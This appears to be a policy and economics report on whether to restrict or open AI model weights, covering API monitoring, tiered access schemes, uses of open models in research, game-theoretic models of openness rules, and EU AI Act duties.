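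How long a restriction delays an attacker depends on what the attacker would do instead. In 2023 Chan and colleagues considered someone who has to train a model from scratch. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and the cost of matching it halved every nine months, that cost would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Society could use that time to develop broad antiviral drugs, for example. An attacker who can wait for an open model would get a comparable one much sooner. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

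### Logs, refusals and closed accounts

The owner of a closed model controls its price, and every request and answer passes through the owner's computers. The owner can therefore keep a log, notice a pattern across requests that look harmless one at a time, refuse to answer, and close the user's account.

None of this works on a downloaded copy. The user's own machine does all the calculation and sends nothing back to the developer, who has no log to inspect and no account to close. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a user who controls the software can usually delete it. Toh and Jain explain that tests before release don't help much either, because they apply only to the version the developer tested. Other people then tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, and nobody has to test what they produce.

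A log matters to the argument about costs because it might identify the attacker. Suppose a fraudster who uses an API has a 5% chance of getting caught and would lose $200,000 in fines and earnings. That adds $10,000 to the expected cost, far more than any training fee. In the earlier example, it would raise the cost from $15,000 to $25,000 and reduce the number who go ahead from 700 to 500. A false identity lowers the chance of getting caught, and the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 suggest that false identities are easy to get.

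Stanford HAI argues that a fine-tuning API makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one, since removing the safeguards was equally easy in both. Toh and Jain reply, in effect, that the provider can still detect the altered model and withdraw it. These positions are compatible, because the training may cost the same twenty cents in both cases, but only the API customer risks having the provider withdraw the model.

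### Approved users and tiers of release

If a model's danger depends on who uses it, a developer can give fuller access to people it has checked. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, which approved users can prompt but not train. According to Zhang, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability and offered restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Zhang also notes that Anthropic has a policy for verifying the identity of Claude users.

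Biology shows why such programmes need more than a choice between answering and refusing. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes requests that a model should refuse from the public but answer for verified researchers. Another 144 prompts are close to risky topics but harmless, and models should always answer them. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. On the requests that models should refuse from the public, the refusal rates of the most and least cautious models differed by more than 90 percentage points. A biologist or someone with worse intentions could therefore respond to one company's refusal by asking another company's model.

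Toh and Jain propose common rules on access for the whole industry. They would sort AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research, business and development | Registered users, with more checks as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable or consequential work | Approved organisations, with full records | Not available for download |

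A system's tier depends on what it can do, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and what it is for and how safe it has proved. Each of these four factors indicates a tier, and the highest one applies. For instance, a small protein-design model might belong in Tier 1 for its general ability and independence. But if its field put it in Tier 3, nobody could download it, although developers usually publish such models openly today.

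Toh and Jain also describe access with a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that anyone can download the model anonymously. It resembles the openness index of Qiu and colleagues, except that a regulator would set a maximum, whereas in the economic model the upstream developer chooses the most profitable level. The maximum must not rise as a system becomes more capable, independent or consequential, and must not fall as the evidence of its safety improves. Toh and Jain give no values for the maximum, so two regulators could follow the rule and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

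Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be kept under control. They object that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A strict reading of the rule in *Beyond the Binary* could therefore keep every highly capable model closed indefinitely. Zhang's proposal would make the question easier to answer. Before testing, a developer would specify the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It could then report that a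 model is safe against one person with $500 and a weekend, without claiming that it is safe against a team with $1 million and a year.

### The case against vetting

Checking someone's identity and employer gives only weak evidence of what that person will do. If 20 applicants to a programme are dishonest and the check stops 90% of them, two get in. If they use the model through an API, its owner may notice the misuse and close their accounts. If the programme hands out weights, a single leak defeats the vetting, as happened with Llama. Vetting therefore works much better for hosted models than for downloads.

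Restriction also burdens honest people, including some who never apply. A bank has lawyers to fill in the forms, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not think access is worth a week of correspondence, and may have no employer to vouch for them. Zhang points out that attackers need to find only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them, so neglected software is a natural target. A programme that admits large companies but misses the volunteer may leave those companies exposed as well, since they probably use the volunteer's code.

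Some defensive research can't be done through an API. AISI says that part of its safety work requires access to weights. A government institute can probably negotiate access with a developer, but a graduate student studying why safeguards fail under fine-tuning will more likely work on whatever open model is available, and may learn little about the closed models that matter most.

The broadest objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power. Chan and colleagues expect wealthy companies and states to adapt the best models to their own purposes whether or not access is restricted, and to use them to influence what the public believes. Wider access would let civil-society groups tune their own models, for example to check facts. Under a vetting scheme, such a group might have to ask the company it wants to scrutinise for permission. Toh and Jain would prefer that independent bodies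 decide who gets access, and would keep the middle tier broad, but they accept that restricting the most capable models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

They also accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish their models regardless of the rules, so they expect tiers to make the spread of powerful models slower and more expensive, not to stop it. If a rival publishes an equally capable model six months after the first developer withholds one, the restriction has delayed both the fraudsters and the honest researchers who failed the check by six months. Whether that delay was worthwhile depends largely on how many flaws the approved defenders fixed in the meantime.

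## What restriction does to useful adaptation, and whether openness rules restore it

Researchers who can't get fuller access to a closed model can often use an open one instead. CSET examined what they do with open models by searching for well-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight model families, such as Llama 3 or Mistral, in the title or abstract. It reviewed 516 papers and found 242 that used a model in a way that needed the weights. Many did several things at once:

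| Use | Share of the papers that needed weights |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining a model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing a model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pre-training on large, general datasets | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

These figures don't measure how much research needs access to model weights. CSET deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model, and other papers only mentioned one in the abstract.

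CSET reviewed about 200 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found that researchers did almost nothing with those models except prompt them. None of the researchers fine-tuned either model. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. One reason there are so few is that a commercial service reveals little about how it trains the model, which CSET says weakens most scientific work that uses such a service.

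For someone who studies training itself, a fine-tuning API is therefore a poor substitute for the weights. In 2021, Stanford researchers invented prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its weights unchanged, and demonstrated it on GPT-2. Other papers have cited the work more than 4,000 times. The researchers could not have tested the idea through an API that let them change only a few settings.

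A before-and-after comparison in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that research activity among people who work on language models rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA. But the release came three months after ChatGPT, when interest in the whole field was surging, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the availability of the weights.

Researchers still rely heavily on open models. At the latest meetings of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

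### Why 150,000 derivatives say little about value

Outside research, the usual evidence for the benefits of open weights is the number of derivatives, which are models that people have made from another model and uploaded. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By November 30, when Hugging Face (2026) published its next report, the count had passed 170,000. Counts also differ by source. Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

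An undated table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts derivatives by type. Three rows show how much a total can hide:

| Developer of the original | All derivatives | Adapters (small sets of added weights) | Fine-tuned models | Quantized copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 37,779 | 812 | 211 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |

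Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has almost exactly as many derivatives as Meta, but nearly all of them are adapters. Quantized copies also count as derivatives, though quantizing a model only makes it cheaper to run, without training it on anything new. The small version of Thomson that Thomson Reuters published would count as one derivative, the same as a student's exercise. A tuned model that a company keeps private isn't counted at all.

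A model's popularity doesn't measure its quality. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that few people had adopted models from newer Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, although a handful of Chinese companies were making strong ones. Adoption counts also don't show what people would have done without a model's weights. Someone who tuned Qwen might have tuned Llama instead, with little loss, or written a better prompt.

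### What custom models gain, and when a newer model is enough

Test scores from before and after training are better evidence. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained to use software tools. Its accuracy rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 70.6% with a newer method in which the model learns from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations. CSET describes a project at Ohio State University whose tuned open model beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Thinking Machines Lab also says that business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models on the customers' tasks, but it sells the service they used.

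The chemistry result also shows how quickly such an advantage can become outdated. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were leading models in early 2024, but a chemist can now prompt a much better one. OpenAI gave a similar reason for closing its fine-tuning service. The results for Thomson support that reason, since GLM-5.2 nearly matched Thomson's legal scores without any training by Thomson Reuters.

How much a developer loses by not being able to train the best model depends on the field. In a software engineering test reported by 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41. A developer doing similar work can tune an open model and lose almost no performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other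 open models scored below 10%. Even if training added 28 points, as it did for the small model learning to use tools, DeepSeek's model would still be 22 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A scientist therefore has to choose between a strong model that only OpenAI can train and a trainable one that is much worse at the work.

### Why the owner of a strong model keeps it closed

Outside improvements can also benefit the upstream developer, who may share in the revenue. The game built by Qiu and colleagues, whose downstream cost formula makes improvement infinitely expensive as openness approaches zero, also shows why the owner might restrict access anyway. The upstream developer's profit is

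(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − *p*

As before, ω is openness, δ is the upstream developer's agreed share of revenue, α₀ and α₁ are performance before and after the downstream developer's work, and c is the cost of hosting. The new quantities are ε (epsilon), the benefit to the owner's reputation from each unit of performance in an open model, and *p*, a penalty the owner pays only if the model is less open than a regulator's threshold, θ (theta). α₀ω is the cost of releasing the model, including documentation and safety work.

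Suppose the two developers split revenue evenly, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and there is no penalty. If the owner of an almost closed model opens it by a small amount ω, the formula gives these changes in profit:

- lost revenue, after the gain in reputation: 0.4α₀ω
- cost of release: α₀ω
- saving on hosting: 0.01α₀ω
- net gain from the downstream developer's improvement: 0.1225ω

The first three add up to a loss of 1.39α₀ω, which grows with the model's starting performance, α₀, while the gain from outside improvement stays the same. Opening the model therefore pays only if α₀ is below about 0.09. A model with a starting performance of 1 already earns its owner about 0.49, and opening it would give up part of that income for a comparatively small improvement. Qiu and colleagues assume the size of the release cost. If release were free, the cut-off would rise to about 0.31, but owners would still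 close the strongest models.

Real releases follow the same pattern. Habibi found that a model 10 points better than the best open one, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other businesses to open a model of similar quality, perhaps because outside improvements could help their many products. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, as Xu and colleagues note, but in the autumn it released the weights of Muse-Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a permissive licence.

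### A rule that helps both developers

Qiu and colleagues find that an openness rule can leave both developers better off when the starting model is weak. Their example has a starting performance of 0.1, hosting costs of 0.05 and a reputation benefit of 0.1. With no rule, the upstream developer keeps the model almost closed, final performance is 0.102, and each developer earns about 0.048. If the regulator sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the upstream developer opens the model to 0.6. Final performance then rises to 0.275, while the upstream developer earns 0.058 and the downstream developer earns 0.109.

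Even if both can gain, they need a rule because they agree on the split before the upstream developer chooses how open to make the model. In the next table, the first and fourth rows are results from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Agreed upstream share, then the owner's choice | Upstream developer earns | Downstream developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, keeps the model closed | 0.048 | 0.048 |
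| 53%, opens it to 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| 97%, keeps it closed, no penalty | 0.092 | 0.003 |
| 97%, opens it to 0.6 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| 97%, keeps it closed, pays 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.003 |

At a 53% share, the owner would lose money by opening the model. The owner of a model at 0.6 collects only 40% of its agreed share, so a 97% share would give it about 39% of the revenue, enough to make opening worthwhile compared with the original deal. But once it had secured 97%, it could earn more by keeping the model closed, which would leave the downstream developer with almost nothing. The developer can foresee this and won't agree to the deal. The penalty makes a promise to open the model believable, because breaking it would reduce the owner's profit from 0.058 to 0.042.

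### Rules that are too strict

The smallest penalty that works depends on the threshold. Qiu and colleagues draw this relationship as an indifference curve, along which the owner earns the same whether it meets the threshold or stays closed and pays. With the upstream share held at 97%, the same example gives these points:

| Openness threshold | Penalty at which the owner is indifferent | Owner's profit if it complies |
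|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.027 |
| 1 | None: it would rather withdraw than comply | −0.043 |

The paper's general formula gives higher penalties because it uses the same final performance for open and closed models. For a threshold of 0.6, it gives about 0.11 or 0.20, depending on which performance value is used. Either figure would make a penalty of 0.05 too weak, which contradicts the paper's example. Comparing the owner's profits directly avoids this problem.

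If the regulator keeps the penalty at 0.05 but demands full openness, the upstream developer would lose 0.043 by complying, so it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. This cuts the two developers' joint profit from about 0.095 to 0.045. Nash bargaining splits that profit evenly here, so each ends up with about 0.023 instead of 0.048. The upstream developer pays the penalty directly, and the downstream developer pays through a smaller share of the revenue. Neither has a new reason to improve the model, so performance stays at 0.102. A penalty above 0.095 would wipe out the joint profit, and the upstream developer would withdraw the model.

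A strong model leaves much less room for a useful rule. When starting performance is 1, Qiu and colleagues find that a rule can increase fine-tuning and the downstream developer's profit only at the upstream developer's expense. With hosting costs of 0.01, a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.9, their formulas imply that a rule raises final performance from 1 to 1.12 and the downstream developer's profit from 0.491 to 0.526, but cuts the upstream developer's profit from 0.492 to 0.112. The upstream developer loses about eleven times as much as the downstream developer gains, mostly because releasing the model costs 0.5. That cost is an assumption, so the ratio isn't a forecast, but the size of the cost could decide whether a rule is worthwhile.

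### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In the game by Qiu and colleagues, the two developers bargain over the revenue share, and the downstream developer has no rival model to switch to. In the November 2026 version of the game by Xu and colleagues, the upstream developer sets its own fee, and the downstream developer can switch to a rival. In the first period, the upstream developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to make its model, and the downstream developer adapts the model. In the second period, a newcomer offers a rival model at the low fee.

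Experience with the established model makes it cheaper to adapt next time, whereas openness also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. At equal fees, the downstream developer stays with the established supplier if

*k* × (adaptation in the first period) ≥ openness in the first period

where *k* measures how much the experience helps. Depending on *k*, the supplier does best with one of three strategies:

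- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and let the customer leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness, so that the rival's model remains expensive to adapt.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee and open the model further. The customer then uses it so much that its experience outweighs the help that openness gives the rival.

The formulas give the following results for one of the paper's examples, in which the fee is 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can't exceed 1.5.

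| Strategy | *k* | Fee | Openness | Adaptation, first period | Model used in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | Newcomer's |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Established supplier's |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Established supplier's |

Qiu and colleagues attribute restriction to the revenue a strong model can earn without outside help. In this game the two models are equally capable, and the supplier restricts access to keep a customer from leaving. A supplier using the Defend strategy might publish less about its model even if publishing cost nothing.

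### The openness trap

Suppose a regulator requires every supplier to choose full openness. A supplier using Harvest is already fully open. A supplier using Defend has to open its model fully but keeps the same fee, so first-period adaptation rises from 1.67 to 3.13.

Under Dominate, the supplier charges a low fee to keep the customer, but a rule requiring full openness makes the rival's model so easy to adapt that the customer will leave anyway. The supplier therefore switches to Harvest and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Openness rises only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.5, while first-period adaptation falls by 42%, from 5.42 to 3.13. In the second period, adaptation rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the rival's model is easier to adapt. The rule reduces the combined total of the three companies' profits and the benefit to users by about 3% over the two periods. Xu and colleagues call this an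 openness trap.

The trap covers a narrow range in this example. In the game, *k* can be at most about 0.267. The supplier chooses Dominate once *k* reaches about 0.237, but the rule does net harm only when *k* is above about 0.257. Between 0.237 and 0.257, the rule raises the fee and reduces adaptation in the first period, but the gain in the second period is larger than the first-period loss.

The trap can disappear if the downstream developer can take its experience to another model, as Thomson Reuters did with its data and tests, because a low fee is then less likely to keep the developer with the supplier. A company whose prompts and software depend on the quirks of one model has more to lose from switching. The trap can also disappear if the published material does little to help people adapt a rival's model. If a newcomer has to pay to enter the market, a rule that stops the supplier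 from keeping the newcomer out can do more good than harm.

Governments could instead subsidise the use of models, but suppliers can raise fees in response to that too. In another of the paper's examples, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays 0.5 towards the fee for each unit of use. For some values of *k*, the supplier moves from Dominate to Defend and charges 2.5. The downstream developer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8 without it, and adapts the model less.

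### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act rewards open release without requiring it. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption, as Qiu and colleagues note. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models licensed only for non-commercial use, such as the small version of Thomson.

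In the game, the penalty for staying closed corresponds to the paperwork that an open model avoids. At a threshold of 0.6, the penalty had to exceed 0.034, or about a third of the revenue from the closed product, to make opening the model worthwhile. A company with revenue of $300 million would have to save about $100 million by opening its model, far more than the paperwork is likely to cost. A company can also keep its model closed and avoid the Act's fines by doing the paperwork. Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could impose them from August 2, 2026.

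The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. The owners with the most to lose from opening their models therefore get little legal relief for doing so. The exemption mainly benefits developers of less powerful models, some of whom would have published them anyway. Singapore's framework defines openness more strictly. According to Qiu and colleagues, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch, including the data. If owners had to pay a penalty for missing that standard, many might do so and keep their models closed.

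Xu and colleagues distinguish the public summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires from the documentation that goes only to regulators or business customers. Neither kind of disclosure necessarily makes a rival's model much easier to adapt, so the Act's duties need not cause an openness trap.

The Act could also discourage adaptation directly, by treating someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one. Under the July 2025 guidelines, this applies when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

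The hospital's fine-tuning falls far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so training an 8-billion-weight model on 3 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Even the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10²², is about 230,000 times as high. The hospital may still have other duties under the Act if its tool counts as a high-risk medical product.

A project the size of Thomson could be a closer case. At $3 an hour per chip, $450,000 buys 150,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the final run takes about 5.4 × 10²³ calculations. That exceeds a third of the base model's training computation if the base model took less than 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If nobody outside Alibaba could estimate the base model's total, the run would be well over the threshold for an ordinary model and well under the one for a model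 with systemic risk. An upstream developer's failure to disclose how much computation its training took could therefore change the legal position of a company that builds on its model.

Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the model poses a systemic risk, which brings further duties. In the economic model, this would be a fixed cost of fine-tuning. It could deter a few large projects but adds nothing to the cost of an ordinary LoRA adapter.

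### What nobody has measured

No dataset records what the same improvement costs at each tier of access. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes with weekly download records for 851,000 models, covering 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. These records show which models people download, but not what a tuned model earns or what its maker would have used instead. Hugging Face also has no record of the improvements people gave up because they couldn't get access.

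Neither game has been fitted to a real market. Qiu and colleagues compare their results with the general pattern of releases, but they choose the release cost, the reputation benefit and the penalty themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that a transparency score measures how much a developer has disclosed, not how much work the disclosures save. Lasting customer relationships do not establish the value of *k* either, since customers may stay with a supplier simply because its model is better.

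In a more direct test that has been proposed, researchers would give teams different amounts of experience with one model, then ask every team to reach the same quality on new tasks, using either that model or a rival model. Suppose inexperienced teams need 60 hours with either model, while experienced teams need 40 with the familiar one and 54 with the rival. Experience then saves 20 hours on the familiar model and six on the rival, so 30% of the benefit carries over. Repeating the test with different amounts of published material would show how much openness helps with each model.

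OpenAI could study the customers it is cutting off from fine-tuning. Its records could show how many tuned models customers replaced with prompts to a newer model and how many they stopped using without doing so. Researchers would also need to ask customers who moved to an open model elsewhere what the move cost and whether the result was as good. A simple comparison between customers who lost access in July and those who can train until January would be misleading, because OpenAI cut off the less active customers first.
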